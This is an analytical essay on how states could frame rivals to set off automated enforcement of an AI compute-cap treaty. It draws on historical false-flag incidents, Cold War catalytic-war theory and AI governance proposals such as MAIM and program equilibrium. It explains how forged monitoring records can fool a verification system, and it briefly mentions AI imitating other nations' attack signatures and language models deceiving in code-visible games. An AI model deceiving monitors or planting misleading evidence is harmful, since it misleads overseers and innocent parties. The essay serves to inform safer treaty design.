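# Framing a rival to trigger automated enforcement: staged incidents, catalytic war and how to design against them

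## The framer, the target and the enforcer

Some writers now propose letting machines handle part of the enforcement of agreements between states, by imposing an agreed penalty as soon as evidence of a violation meets a stated condition. A state that can tamper with the evidence could then get a rival punished for something the rival did not do. People framed their enemies long before computers, but with an automatic penalty the framer has to satisfy a rule rather than persuade a government.

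In a hypothetical case, three states, Ardia, Belmar and Corvan, agree to cap the computing power that each may use to train AI systems. They set up a monitoring system that collects records from data centres, chip makers and power companies. If the records show a state above the cap, the system cuts off that state's supply of new chips for two years, without needing approval from any official. Belmar keeps to the cap. Ardia, which is behind Belmar in AI and wants to catch up, plants records of a large Belmari data centre that does not exist. These records put Belmar above the cap, so the system cuts off its chips, and a year later Ardia is ahead in AI.

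Ardia is the framer, the party that stages or provokes a violation. Belmar is the target, the rival that the framer wants punished. The monitoring system is the enforcer, the party or system that punishes. In other settings, the enforcer can be a government, an alliance or a council of states. The trigger rule is the stated condition under which the enforcer acts. Corvan did nothing, but it also profits from Belmar's fall, so it becomes a suspect if the fraud is discovered.

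A trigger rule is a condition on evidence. No system can directly observe that Belmar exceeded the cap, so it can only check whether certain records show more than a certain amount of computing. That evidence can mislead the enforcer by accident or because a framer made it misleading. The resulting error can be a false alarm, in which the enforcer perceives a violation that never took place, or a misidentification, in which it blames the wrong party for an act that did happen. Ardia deliberately caused a false alarm. If it had run a secret data centre and let Belmar take the blame, it would have caused a misidentification. A low error rate in ordinary operation is therefore less reassuring for Belmar than it might seem, since it measures accidental errors from a period when perhaps nobody was trying to cause them.

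### Four acts that are easy to confuse

A false-flag operation is an act that its author disguises as someone else's work. The term covers several different purposes, but it leaves out some kinds of framing. Ardia's forged records, for example, fall outside it because there was no act to disguise.

Framing means making an innocent party appear to have broken a rule so that an enforcer punishes it. Provocation has the same aim, but the violation is real. Ardia might threaten Belmar in private until the Belmari government decides it must exceed the cap to defend itself. The evidence against Belmar is then true, so better attribution (deciding who carried out an act) would not help Belmar. Only a rule that considers what happened before the violation could help it.

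A state may also disguise its own act as someone else's. Suppose Ardia steals chip designs from Corvan and leaves traces that point to Belmar. Ardia wants the designs and wants to escape blame. It would prefer that Corvan never notice the theft. Belmar may suffer as a result, but that was not Ardia's purpose.

In a pretext, a state that already means to attack stages an outrage and blames it on its victim to justify the attack, as Japanese officers did at Mukden in 1931 and Germany did at Gleiwitz in 1939. The attacker wants to persuade an audience, at home or abroad, but it does not need an enforcer because it punishes the victim itself.

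These acts can be told apart by what the stager loses if no third party reacts. A framer's or provoker's plan fails completely, while a thief using a false name loses nothing and an attacker whose pretext fails loses some sympathy but still attacks. Framing and provocation therefore need an enforcer, and these are the acts that automatic punishment makes more attractive. A famous pretext is weaker evidence about automated enforcement than it looks. Real operations can mix purposes. The theft from Corvan would also be framing if Ardia hoped that Corvan would retaliate against Belmar. When the punishment is war and a third party deliberately sets two powers against each other, it is usually called catalytic war.

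### Why states might want automatic punishment

An automated enforcer is a system that imposes an agreed penalty when its rule is met, with little or no human decision at that moment. People still write the rule beforehand and may review the result later, so automation comes in degrees. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty on AI, sits near the human end, because people examine the evidence and the accused can respond. A state with a complaint notifies the accused state, which must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. An Executive Council then rules on whether there was a violation, and it can demand extra monitoring or the surrender of AI hardware. These deadlines are short by diplomatic standards because the drafters hope governments will wait for a ruling before acting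 alone, though they concede that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires.

The usual argument for automatic enforcement is about credibility. Punishing a violation hurts the punisher too, who may lose trade or a friendship and perhaps risk retaliation. A state that expects the others not to punish it for these reasons has little reason to obey. The remedy is to commit in advance to a response that one might not choose when the time comes, and a machine that acts without asking for approval is a strong form of commitment.

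Speed also matters, particularly for AI, where some people expect a small lead to become decisive within months or even days. If they are right, allowing five days for an explanation and then deliberating could be too slow. A council's member states also have friends and enemies, whereas a fixed rule would treat Corvan's ally and Corvan's rival alike, provided the rule is fairly written and the sensors cover every country equally well.

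Each of these advantages also helps Ardia. If nobody can call off the penalty, it goes ahead even when officials in Corvan have begun to suspect fraud. A fast penalty leaves Belmar no time to invite inspectors to the empty field where its data centre supposedly stands. A rule that ignores who benefits leaves out the best clue that something is wrong. Automation can still be the right choice, since a framer can deceive a council too, and a punishment that everyone expects to fail deters nobody. But a designer who wants the credibility and speed must accept some risk of framing.

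### The main proposals

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's *AGI and Lock-in* (Forethought, 2023) describes the most ambitious arrangement. It assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. Groups with different values who can live with a compromise could then jointly design AI systems that embody it and give those systems the means to enforce it, including military means. The paper suggests this could solve commitment problems, in which two states forgo a bargain they both prefer to fighting because neither can trust the other to keep it later. One goal it imagines such systems preserving is a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction. The paper argues that the arrangement is feasible but mostly leaves aside how likely it is, and it acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to make AI systems reliably pursue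 the goals their designers intend.

They mainly worry about whether an institution of this kind would stay loyal to its purpose over very long periods. To remove random drift, for example, they suggest running many AI systems with slightly different backgrounds and taking a majority vote. The vote does very little against a framer, because voting cancels errors that affect the systems independently, and a forged record reaches all of them. The enforcer in the invented case could follow the treaty perfectly and still ruin Belmar if it had the facts wrong. The surveillance they also discuss might help more. They reckon that a dominant institution would have the resources for an AI system to watch every person, which would make planting evidence much harder. However, sovereign states seem unlikely to accept that for the sake of a computing cap.

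*Freeing Thucydides* describes a more gradual path to a similar outcome. It expects that leaders will already rely on AI systems to run armies and economies, so those systems will make the deals between states and may end up enforcing them. The essay grants that every verification mechanism itself needs verifying, but argues that an agreement requires only enough verification, partly because concealment at scale is hard. This is a good argument about catching cheats, but it applies only in part to framing. If facts are that easy to discover, an inspector will also discover that Belmar's data centre does not exist, but the inspection has to happen before the penalty is imposed.

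A more mathematical idea, Moshe Tennenholtz's program equilibrium of 2004, puts the commitment into code that the other side can read. Each player submits a computer program instead of a move, and the program takes the other players' source code as input and outputs a move, as *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) explains. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Suppose both submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise defects. Both then cooperate. If one player switches to a greedier program, the two programs no longer match, so the other program defects and the player who switched ends up worse off. Neither player therefore has a reason to switch. Tennenholtz proved that programs can sustain the outcomes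 that *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) calls individually rational, in which every player gets at least what it could secure against hostile opponents.

The early programs were fragile because they tested for identity. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that two players willing to cooperate will defect against each other if one writes in C++ and the other in Python. In enforcement terms, the trigger rule raises a false alarm over a harmless difference. Some later designs instead look for a proof that the other program will cooperate. Others cooperate with a small probability ε and otherwise simulate the opponent and respond to what it does, so the chain of nested simulations eventually stops. With three players, however, each simulation starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average. When ε is below one half, that is more than one, so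 the simulations multiply.

A bigger limitation for designers is that readable code shows what each state has promised to do, but not what it has done. The approach is attractive because, as *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) puts it, players can condition cooperation on "verifiable properties of the opponent's program". But a computing cap applies to buildings, chips and electricity, none of which are in Belmar's source code. Any program that enforces the cap therefore has to rely on outside reports, which Ardia can tamper with.

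Deterrence by sabotage could begin without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a regime they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states sabotage any rival that makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists the possible steps, from cyberattacks and poisoning models up to destroying data centres or chip supply chains. Under MAIM, the enforcer is a rival government, and its red line serves as a trigger rule.

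Misattribution came up quickly in the replies. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, object that it is clear who launched a nuclear attack, while advanced AI could imitate the coding styles and operational signatures of other nations. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) similarly argues that launch-detection satellites and nuclear forensics mean a nuclear attacker cannot expect to get away with it, but that AI might change this through weapons that are hard to trace or disinformation that hides the perpetrator. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that MAIM does not depend on attribution, because the risk of sabotage deters a state whether or not anyone can name the saboteur.

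This is a fair answer to the objection as Wildeford and Delaney put it, but it leaves a framer two openings. First, the saboteur still has to be right about the project it destroys, and a third state could give it false information about that project. Second, the victim may want to retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney mention that the United States could commit itself in advance to massive retaliation for any such attack. A third state would then have a motive to make the sabotage look like another state's work, so that the United States would retaliate against that state.

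The debate has mostly looked at errors other than framing. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), describes an honest false alarm in which Washington mistakes a Chinese cloud-computing programme for a race to superintelligence and activates its sabotage plans, unless they have already activated automatically. When he discusses disinformation, he means a state understating its own progress, not exaggerating a rival's. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* gives seven conditions for deterrence, including that nobody can take the unwanted action without crossing the red line and that states can monitor the line. It does not list the converse, that nobody can make an uncrossed line look crossed, though one could read this into the monitoring condition. The analysis also sets aside cases in which a third party is the deterrer.

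### What exists today

Very little of this exists. No treaty caps AI computing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) discusses limits on the size of training runs as one of several hypothetical futures, and the treaty with the Executive Council is a draft. The AI enforcers in *AGI and Lock-in* and *Freeing Thucydides* are proposals about future technology. MAIM is partly a prediction and partly a recommendation. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney gives its dynamics about a 25% chance of delaying AI development by at least six months, and thinks the stability of any such regime would depend crucially on verification. Arnold wrote in August 2025 that AI-assisted verification tools did not yet exist. A month later, Hendrycks and Khoja called the early work promising.

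Some parts of this scenario are already real. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) notes that smart contracts, programs that run automatically on a blockchain such as Ethereum, can inspect one another. Researchers have also let language models play games in which the players see each other's code, and *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) cites results in which the models both cooperated and deceived. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services facilities in the Middle East, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), though Iran was responding to a military operation, not enforcing a rule about AI.

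A designer therefore has no failures of a running AI treaty to learn from and has to begin with the historical record, which shows when staged incidents moved a third party to act and when they failed to. Next, the designer can calculate what a framer stands to gain by weighing the value of the rival's punishment against the resources the attempt would take and the risk of exposure. Evidence requirements, delays and penalties for false accusation all change that calculation, so choosing them before doing it would be guesswork. The last step is to test the design in a simulation where people playing Ardia try to get an innocent party punished, and to rewrite the rules wherever they succeed.

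## What staged incidents have achieved

The six incidents in the table date from 1931 to 1962. Governments or their soldiers staged four of them, and a fifth was proposed but never carried out. Historians still disagree about who was responsible for the sixth, the bombing of Kassa.

| Incident | Who staged it | Intended audience | What happened next | How the truth came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
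| Mukden, 18 September 1931 | Japanese soldiers | Foreign powers and the League of Nations | The League refused to recognise Japan's new state in Manchuria | A League commission rejected Japan's plea of self-defence in September 1932; later accounts blame a Japanese soldier |
| Gleiwitz, 31 August 1939 | The German SS | The foreign press and the German public | Britain and France sided with Poland | Testimony at Nuremberg, December 1945 |
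| Mainila, 26 November 1939 | The Red Army, on the established view | Mainly the Soviet public | Soviet papers reported mass support for war; the League expelled the Soviet Union | Finland denied the charge within two days; Russian archives opened in the 1990s |
| Kassa, 26 June 1941 | Unknown | The Hungarian government, if anyone staged it | Hungary declared war on the Soviet Union the next day | Historians still dispute it |
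| Egypt, July 1954 (the Lavon affair) | Israeli military intelligence | Britain and the United States | Neither dropped the Egyptian government over the bombs | Egypt made arrests within weeks; Israel let the bombers confess in 1975 |
| Operation Northwoods, March 1962 | The US Joint Chiefs of Staff proposed it | World opinion and the United Nations | President Kennedy would not discuss using force | The memorandum drew wide attention in 2001 |

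### Pretexts for the stager's own war

On the night of 18 September 1931, dynamite exploded on the Japanese-owned South Manchuria Railway in north-eastern China. A soldier of Japan's 29th Regiment set it off, according to *The Lytton Report*, a note by the bookseller Crouch Rare Books on the League of Nations' inquiry. Japan accused Chinese dissidents and invaded Manchuria. China appealed for help, and the League's Council first tried to negotiate, then sent a commission under the Earl of Lytton. By the time the commission reached China in April 1932, the Japanese army had set up a puppet state called Manchukuo, according to a Library of Congress summary.

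The commissioners signed their report on 4 September 1932, almost a year after the explosion. Time's *Japan China Five Wise Westerners* reported their findings that Japan's operations that night were not legitimate self-defence and that no genuine independence movement had created the new regime. According to *Manchurian Dispute*, a newspaper summary of the report, they did not rule out that officers on the spot had believed they were defending themselves, so the explosion may have fooled some of the Japanese army too. The League refused to recognise Manchukuo and proposed ways to restore Chinese control, which China accepted. Japan had failed to convince the League, but it rejected the proposals and kept Manchuria. Crouch Rare Books dates its withdrawal from the League to 1935.

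Germany had even less need to be believed. On the evening of 31 August 1939, SS men posing as Poles attacked a radio station near Gleiwitz, close to the Polish border, and Germany invaded Poland the next day. On 20 December 1945, prosecutors at Nuremberg read out a sworn statement by Alfred Naujocks, who led the raid. Naujocks said that Reinhard Heydrich, head of the security police, had given him the task around 10 August and told him that the foreign press and German propaganda needed proof of Polish attacks. Hitler seems to have expected little from such proof. In notes of a speech on 22 August, catalogued by Harvard Law School as *2nd Fuhrer's speech before the Chief Military Commanders*, he promised his generals a propagandist reason for starting the war and added that nobody would later ask the victor whether it was true.

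Foreign governments had made up their minds before the raid. A British dispatch from that August argued that if Hitler chose war, his sole purpose would be to destroy Polish independence, whatever he claimed about the treatment of Germans in Poland. Britain and France took Poland's side, but *Hungary must stay out*, in the Hungarian history magazine Rubicon, notes that they declined to give it direct military support.

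The main audience for the incident at Mainila, a Soviet village on the Finnish border, was the Soviet public. The Soviet Union wanted Finnish territory near Leningrad, and Finland had refused the exchange it offered. Pravda's *Outrageous Provocation of Finnish Warmongers* (1939) reported that seven shells had come from Finnish territory on 26 November and killed four Soviet soldiers. By the next morning, Soviet papers were full of reports of protest meetings at factories across the country, which suggests that somebody had planned the coverage before the shells fell. Väinö Tanner, soon to be Finland's foreign minister, later admitted that Finnish politicians had mistaken the press campaign for pressure on Finland, when it was mostly meant to prepare Soviet readers for war.

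Finland quickly denied the shelling and offered evidence. Thurston, the American chargé in Moscow, cabled Washington on 28 November that the Finns had investigated, had seen shells explode on the Soviet side and had logged them at the time. Finland also said its artillery was too far back to reach the village and proposed a joint inquiry. Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, called the denial a mockery of the victims. The Red Army invaded on 30 November, and the League of Nations then expelled the Soviet Union.

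Documents in Russian archives later showed that detailed plans for the attack were ready by the end of that November, and in 1994 President Yeltsin blamed the war on Stalin's aggression. The direct evidence about who fired is weaker. A retired Soviet general told a historian in 1985 that his group had tested a secret projectile at Mainila under precise orders, but he died the following year, before anyone could get further details. In the late 2010s, several Russian writers, some with links to the state, again questioned Finland's innocence.

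The American plan stopped much earlier. The Joint Chiefs of Staff set out the plan, known as Operation Northwoods, in *Justification for US Military Intervention in Cuba* (1962), a memorandum to the Secretary of Defense dated 13 March 1962. According to the National Security Archive (2001), they wrote it because Edward Lansdale, who ran the government's secret campaign against Castro, had asked them for pretexts for an invasion. The chiefs listed incidents that American forces could stage and blame on Cuba, but preferred to begin by provoking a real Cuban reaction. They wanted the United States to look like the injured party to world opinion and the United Nations. They recommended withholding the memorandum from American officers assigned to NATO and from the head of the US delegation to the UN's Military Staff Committee, so the Americans closest to the foreign audience would not have known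 about it.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff also acknowledged that a pretext could only lead to a "political decision", and that military action would follow from that decision. The plan stopped at that stage. When their chairman, General Lemnitzer, told Kennedy that the military had plans for creating plausible pretexts, Kennedy replied that they were not discussing the use of military force, according to Lansdale's record of the meeting, quoted in the Mary Ferrell Foundation's *Operation Northwoods*. Kennedy was rejecting an invasion, and his reply doesn't show what he thought of the staging or how much he had read about it. But the plan needed his approval, and automated enforcement is designed to remove that kind of step.

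In all four cases, whoever staged the incident also attacked, or meant to, so these incidents are pretexts for attack and weak evidence about framing. Japan, Germany and the Soviet Union would have liked foreign sympathy but went ahead without it.

### Attempts to make someone else punish

The Israeli bombings in Egypt are the only case here that certainly aimed to provoke a reaction from third parties. In 1954, Israeli leaders feared that the United States would sell arms to Gamal Abdel Nasser's Egypt and that Britain would give up its military base on the Suez Canal, which they saw as a buffer. Israeli military intelligence therefore ordered a cell of Egyptian Jews to bomb Western and Egyptian buildings (Weiss 2013, *The Lavon Affair*). The planners expected people to blame the Muslim Brotherhood or the Communists. The goal, according to instructions that apparently came from Benjamin Gibli,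 the head of military intelligence, was to break the West's confidence in the regime and prevent Western aid to Egypt. In *A Truly Unfortunate Business*, the historian Michael Oren calls the plan "harebrained" and emphasises the wish to keep the British at their base.

The operation differs somewhat from typical framing because Israel wanted one party blamed and another punished. The Brotherhood was meant to appear guilty of the bombings, and Nasser was meant to lose Western support for failing to keep order. A treaty that penalises a government for whatever happens on its territory would invite the same manoeuvre, because the framer would not have to fake evidence that the government was involved.

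The operation failed within a month. The first bombs exploded on 2 July and injured nobody. The Egyptians, who seem to have had a warning, caught one of the bombers outside a Cairo cinema on 27 July, and because the members all knew each other, the rest of the cell was soon caught too. A court convicted eight people, and Egypt hanged two of them. There is no sign that the bombings persuaded Britain or the United States.

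After the plot was exposed in Egypt, Prime Minister Moshe Sharett, whom the planners had not informed of the operation, told Israel's parliament that the accused were victims of false charges, and Israeli newspapers compared Egypt to Nazi Germany. The hangings led to public demands for retaliation, and on 28 February 1955 Israel raided Gaza and killed 39 Egyptians. According to Weiss, the raid led Nasser to turn to the Soviet bloc for weapons, the United States and Britain punished him by withdrawing their money for the Aswan Dam, and he responded by nationalising the canal. On this account Egypt did lose Western aid, as the planners had wanted, but only after it had acquired the weapons they feared. Each of these events also had other causes, so the bombings were only partly responsible. Israel denied its role until March 1975, when it allowed three of the bombers to say on television that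 they had acted under orders. JTA's *‘Lavon Affair’ still riles Israel* (2004) described the details as only then coming into open discussion. *The Lavon affair*, a page from the Israeli Ministry of Defense's archive, now calls the bombings a false flag operation.

The scandal also seems to include a successful framing. Early in 1955, a two-man committee tried to establish who in Israel had given the order. Avri Elad, one of the operation's agents, produced a document with the signature of the defence minister, Pinhas Lavon. The committee could not decide between Lavon and Gibli, but Lavon was officially in charge of such operations and had to resign on 17 February. A few years later, a secret ministerial investigation concluded that Elad had lied and that the document was a forgery. David Ben-Gurion, who had taken over Lavon's post and then become prime minister, did not publicly clear him.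 If the investigation was right, the forgery worked without convincing the committee, because doubt was enough to bring down a minister who was already in a weak position.

The bombing of Kassa may have been a much larger success, though it may not have been staged. On 26 June 1941, four days after Germany invaded the Soviet Union, three aircraft bombed the city, then in Hungary and now Košice in Slovakia. They killed dozens of people, according to *War and Radicalization* (2023), a chapter that draws on witnesses. An anti-aircraft officer thought the planes looked German but saw red stars on them. Some officials, including the prime minister, László Bárdossy, had doubts, but the government blamed the Soviet Union and declared war. Two women who lived in Kassa at the time remembered that nobody there believed the official story, and one said people suspected a German plot to drag Hungary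 into the war.

Historians have since proposed several culprits. Rubicon treats the raid as Soviet. A scholarly footnote quoted in an online history forum, *Kriegseintritt Ungarns*, lists German planes with Soviet markings, disgruntled Slovak officers and Romanian aircraft as other possibilities. A popular explanation is that Soviet pilots bombed Kassa by mistake while looking for Eperjes (Prešov) in Slovakia. *Analysis of the bombing of Kassa (Košice) based on Slovak archival sources* (2023) finds this unlikely, because Slovak records show almost no Soviet air activity over the country that June and July and no bombing at all, although German units were stationed there. This weakens the case for a mistake but doesn't identify who bombed Kassa. A companion article, *Assumptions and ideas related to the bombing of Kassa, then and now* (2023), reviews the rival theories and concludes that they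 still need a lot of archival work.

If Germany bombed Kassa, the attack was a full case of framing, with the Soviet Union as the target and Hungary as the enforcer. It would also resemble the catalytic wars that nuclear planners later worried about, except that Germany was already fighting the Soviet Union and wanted another ally.

### Did the staging change anyone's decision?

Germany and the Soviet Union would almost certainly have invaded Poland and Finland without the incidents at Gleiwitz and Mainila. Hitler had promised his generals a pretext because he had already chosen war, and the Soviet plans for Finland were ready before the war began. The incidents may have helped to prepare the public for war. The Mukden explosion gave Japan its excuse for a full invasion, but the evidence here does not show whether the army would have moved without one.

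Kassa is the hard case because Hungary did reverse its position. On 23 June, the army's chief of staff, Henrik Werth, told Bárdossy that the Germans would welcome Hungarian help and that staying out could cost Hungary territory. The cabinet refused to volunteer, with only the defence minister's stand-in dissenting, and the head of state, Miklós Horthy, supported the cabinet. Four days later Hungary was at war. The historian Lajos Olasz concludes that the raid "gave the last push" in *Az 1941. júniusi magyar hadba lépés nemzetközi vonatkozásai*, a study of the foreign pressures on Hungary.

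Hungary had been under much pressure to join the war before the raid. Werth had been urging an alliance with Germany since May. Romania and Slovakia had joined the invasion, and Hungarian leaders feared that these rivals would be rewarded with land at Hungary's expense. On 24 June, Bárdossy had told the German envoy that he would not turn down a formal request. Olasz explains that Hitler would not make one because Hungary could then have asked for territory in return. Germany therefore had a motive to stage a raid that would make Hungary join of its own accord, but this does not prove that it did so. Franz Halder, the German army's chief of staff, noted on 27 June that his headquarters had learned of Hungary's declaration from the radio.

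Werth, who had wanted a reason for war, told the German liaison general after the raid that Hungary would strike back. He had not yet reported the bombing to Horthy or obtained his consent. Whoever sent the planes, the bombing influenced a government in which a powerful faction already wanted to act, and the government made its decision within two days despite the prime minister's doubts about the evidence. It seems likely that Hungary would have entered the war eventually, but the raid probably determined when and on what terms.

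This also helps to explain why staged incidents failed to convince other audiences. The League and the Western governments had little wish to endorse Japanese, German or Soviet conquests, and they already distrusted the accusers. The army leadership in Budapest, by contrast, needed hardly any persuading.

### The cases that nobody knows about

Only one attempt to manipulate a third party on this short list was certainly real, and it failed badly. But a perfect framing would not appear on the list, because the punishment looks just and historians record the incident as the target's crime. We therefore can't conclude from the list that framing rarely works.

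The way the known cases came to light makes the problem worse. Naujocks testified because Germany had lost the war. The plans for Finland emerged after the Soviet Union collapsed. The Northwoods memorandum stayed secret for decades, and according to the Mary Ferrell Foundation, researchers have located only one of the several copies of the Northwoods documents that once existed. Egypt caught the Israeli cell because the operation failed. A government that framed a rival successfully, stayed in power and kept its archives shut would not appear in the table, and neither would hackers who passed off an intrusion as someone else's.

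The distortion could be large. Suppose states attempted twenty framings and half of them worked. If historians uncover nine in ten of the failures but only one in ten of the successes, they will know of nine failures and one success, and framing will seem to work 10% of the time instead of 50%. Nobody can correct for this without knowing the real rates of discovery, which are unknown, so a designer should not take any success rate from the historical record.

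People also sometimes mistake an accident for a plot, and Kassa may be an example. An accusation of staging can be false, as it was when Soviet newspapers accused Finland of provocation. Exposing a staged incident does not always replace the original story. More than ninety years after the Mukden incident, the Library of Congress summary of it still attributes the explosion to "anti-Japanese activists".

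The cases do at least show that senior officials in several kinds of government, including a democracy in peacetime, have been willing to propose or order such operations, even when these would harm their own side's interests and sometimes their own people. A treaty designer therefore cannot safely assume that no member would go so far.

### What a designer can take from the cases

Outsiders distrusted Japan and Germany as accusers that were massing troops or already advancing. Such distrust offers less protection than it appears to, because a framer does not have to accuse anyone. In the invented treaty case, the false records arrive through the monitoring system's ordinary channels, and Ardia can stay silent while the system cuts off Belmar's chips.

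On the other hand, automated enforcement leaves no role for someone like Werth, who wanted a war and could treat weak evidence as strong to justify one. Automation could therefore improve enforcement where the likely human enforcer is hostile to the accused. Whether it is an improvement overall depends on whether overeager officials or easily corrupted records are the greater danger, which will differ from treaty to treaty.

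Exposing a staged incident helps the accused state only if the evidence reaches the enforcer. Finland knew at once that the charge against it was false, and within two days it had logged observations to support its denial, but it had no one with the power to examine them before the attack. Belmar would likewise be certain of its innocence but unable to stop the penalty. What matters for a designer is therefore how long an innocent state needs to prove its case to whoever controls the punishment. At Mukden, an official inquiry took almost a year to reject Japan's claim of self-defence. The investigation that found the forgery against Lavon came years after he resigned, and the Kassa case remains unresolved after more than eighty years.

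Correcting a false accusation may not undo its effects. No finding about the planes over Kassa could have returned Hungary to its position on 25 June 1941, the day before the bombing. A ban on chip sales looks much easier to reverse, since the suppliers can start shipping again. If inspectors clear Belmar after a month, it has lost a month of deliveries, but if they need a year, as the League did, Ardia will already be ahead and new chips will not restore Belmar's lead.

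## The Cold War fear that a third party would start a nuclear war

Cold War strategists worried that a third party might start a nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union by making one believe that the other had attacked, a much larger version of the trick suspected at Kassa. Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, called this catalytic war. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), he listed it as one of four ways a war could begin, along with accident, miscalculation and a deliberate decision by one of the two powers. By 1962, a journal article had been devoted to the idea, Donald Kobe's *A Theory of Catalytic War*.

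The nuclear scholar James Johnson explains in an article for West Point's Modern War Institute that the term "catalytic war" comes from chemistry, where a catalyst sets off a reaction but remains unchanged. He also notes that no catalytic nuclear war has ever happened. All the books and government papers on the subject therefore discuss a hypothetical danger.

An ambitious power might want a war between the superpowers, hoping to rise once both were in ruins. A desperate one might only want a stronger state to destroy its enemy, which is ordinary framing with nuclear war as the punishment. People mostly suspected small states that had recently acquired the bomb. When Kahn's book came out, only Britain and France had nuclear weapons besides the superpowers, but many people expected the number of nuclear states to grow quickly. China joined them in 1964.

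Part of the worry was that each new nuclear power would add to the danger, even if it was no more reckless than the others. If each outside nuclear power had a 1% chance of attempting a catalytic attack in any given year, one would expect an attempt about every fifty years with two such powers and about every ten years with ten.

The word "catalytic" has since acquired another meaning in nuclear strategy. In *Nuclear Strategy in the Modern Era* (2014), the political scientist Vipin Narang describes a "catalytic posture", in which a state with a small arsenal hints that it may use its weapons, hoping that a stronger patron, usually the United States, will step in to protect it. His examples are Israel, South Africa and Pakistan. This differs from catalytic war in Kahn's sense because the patron knows who is putting pressure on it and no innocent party is blamed.

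### From one explosion to a war

In the classic version, Corvan and Belmar are nuclear rivals, and Ardia wants Corvan to destroy Belmar. A nuclear weapon explodes in Corvan, and nothing about its arrival shows who sent it. Corvan's leaders have little time, because if this is the start of a larger attack, the next weapons may destroy Corvan's missiles and bombers on the ground. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, while analyzing the debris from an explosion takes days.

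They therefore fall back on what they already believed. Suppose that before the explosion they thought an attack by Belmar was 99 times as likely as an attack by Ardia in disguise. If both explanations fit the explosion equally well, those odds do not change, and they remain 99% sure that Belmar is guilty. Their reasoning is sound, and Ardia is relying on the fact that Belmar really is the more dangerous enemy.

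Corvan then retaliates. Belmar's leaders know they attacked nobody, so they see an unprovoked nuclear strike and respond in kind. Ardia doesn't need to do anything more, because each side now has true evidence of a nuclear attack by the other. Proof that Ardia sent the first bomb would clear Belmar of starting the war, but Corvan would still have struck Belmar.

### Why many strategists thought it would fail

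Johnson (2021), in *'Catalytic nuclear war' in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy*, acknowledges that many people considered the idea unworkable before he tries to revive it. They had good reasons. One was that a state that set off a nuclear war between superpowers would suffer too, because fallout, famine and the collapse of trade cross borders. An ambitious state would gain very little, and even a desperate one would have to think the war less harmful than its present troubles.

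The catalyst would also have to keep its secret from two governments, either of which could destroy it. Everyone who built or delivered the bomb would have to stay silent, probably for life. The bomb's debris could also expose the catalyst. American scientists learned of the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949 from particles in the air, and a new nuclear power might have only one or two weapon designs. If the truth came out before Corvan retaliated, Ardia would have attacked a nuclear power and gained nothing.

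A country with a small arsenal would struggle to imitate a superpower's attack. A superpower that had decided on war would try to destroy the other side's nuclear forces before they could be used, which would take hundreds of weapons arriving at nearly the same time. A single explosion looks more like an accident or an attack by someone with very few bombs. Suppose Corvan's experts think that an attack by a disguised third party is 50 times as likely as a real Belmari attack to consist of a single explosion. The odds that Belmar was responsible then fall from 99 to 1 to about 2 to 1, which is a weak basis for starting a nuclear war.

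Finally, leaders could wait before retaliating. By the mid-1960s both superpowers were putting missiles in submarines and hardened silos, so neither had to fire within minutes to avoid losing the ability to fire at all. They also had a strong reason to wait, because retaliating would probably lead to the destruction of their own country. From the end of August 1963, Washington and Moscow also had a hot line, which the accused country could use to at least deny the attack.

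These doubts compound. Suppose Ardia has a 50% chance of keeping its part hidden for as long as the crisis lasts. Without proof, Corvan's leaders decide Belmar is responsible 20% of the time, and when they do, they start a nuclear war 5% of the time. The attempt then succeeds once in 200 tries. If ten outside powers make one attempt between them every ten years, a catalytic war happens about every 2,000 years. The numbers are invented, but they show how much the leaders' hesitation lowers the risk. If a machine retaliated whenever its rule identified Belmar as responsible, the 5% would become 100% and a war would happen about once a century, even if attempts were no more frequent.

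Someone who took the danger seriously could answer that a catalyst would act during a crisis. Johnson argues that leaders in a crisis tend to assume the worst about each other and are less likely to investigate an attack carefully before blaming someone. Forces may already be on alert, and if conventional fighting has begun, a single explosion no longer seems out of place. The disagreement is about whether frightened leaders would wait the hours or days that an investigation needs. The sceptics only had to show that a catalyst could not count on leaders to retaliate sooner. But a desperate enough government might gamble anyway, and the harm would be so great that even a very small chance deserved attention.

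Little of the sceptics' case applies to automated enforcement of a treaty on computing. A ban on chip sales to Belmar would not expose Ardia to fallout. If the fraud is discovered, Ardia faces an angry neighbour rather than two nuclear powers looking for revenge. Ardia only has to fake a violation of the cap, a far smaller deception than faking the start of a nuclear war. The designers have also deliberately removed the hesitation before a response, to make the penalty credible.

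### What the superpowers told each other

The Soviet government raised the problem officially at the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) with the United States, which opened in Helsinki in November 1969 and moved to Vienna the following April. At the end of that month, the head of the American delegation, Gerard Smith, cabled home that his Soviet counterpart, Vladimir Semenov, had asked for safeguards against accidental and unauthorised launches, agreed courses of action if one happened, and measures to make war less likely "through provocative attack by a third party".

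The summary survives in a note to Smith's *Letter From the Chief of the Delegation to the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks* (1970), which adds that Semenov gave only one concrete example, a geographical limit on missile submarine patrols. If both superpowers kept their submarines out of an area of ocean, a missile fired from there would more likely have come from someone else. But such a limit could also have kept American submarines farther from Soviet targets, so it is hard to know which purpose mattered more in Moscow.

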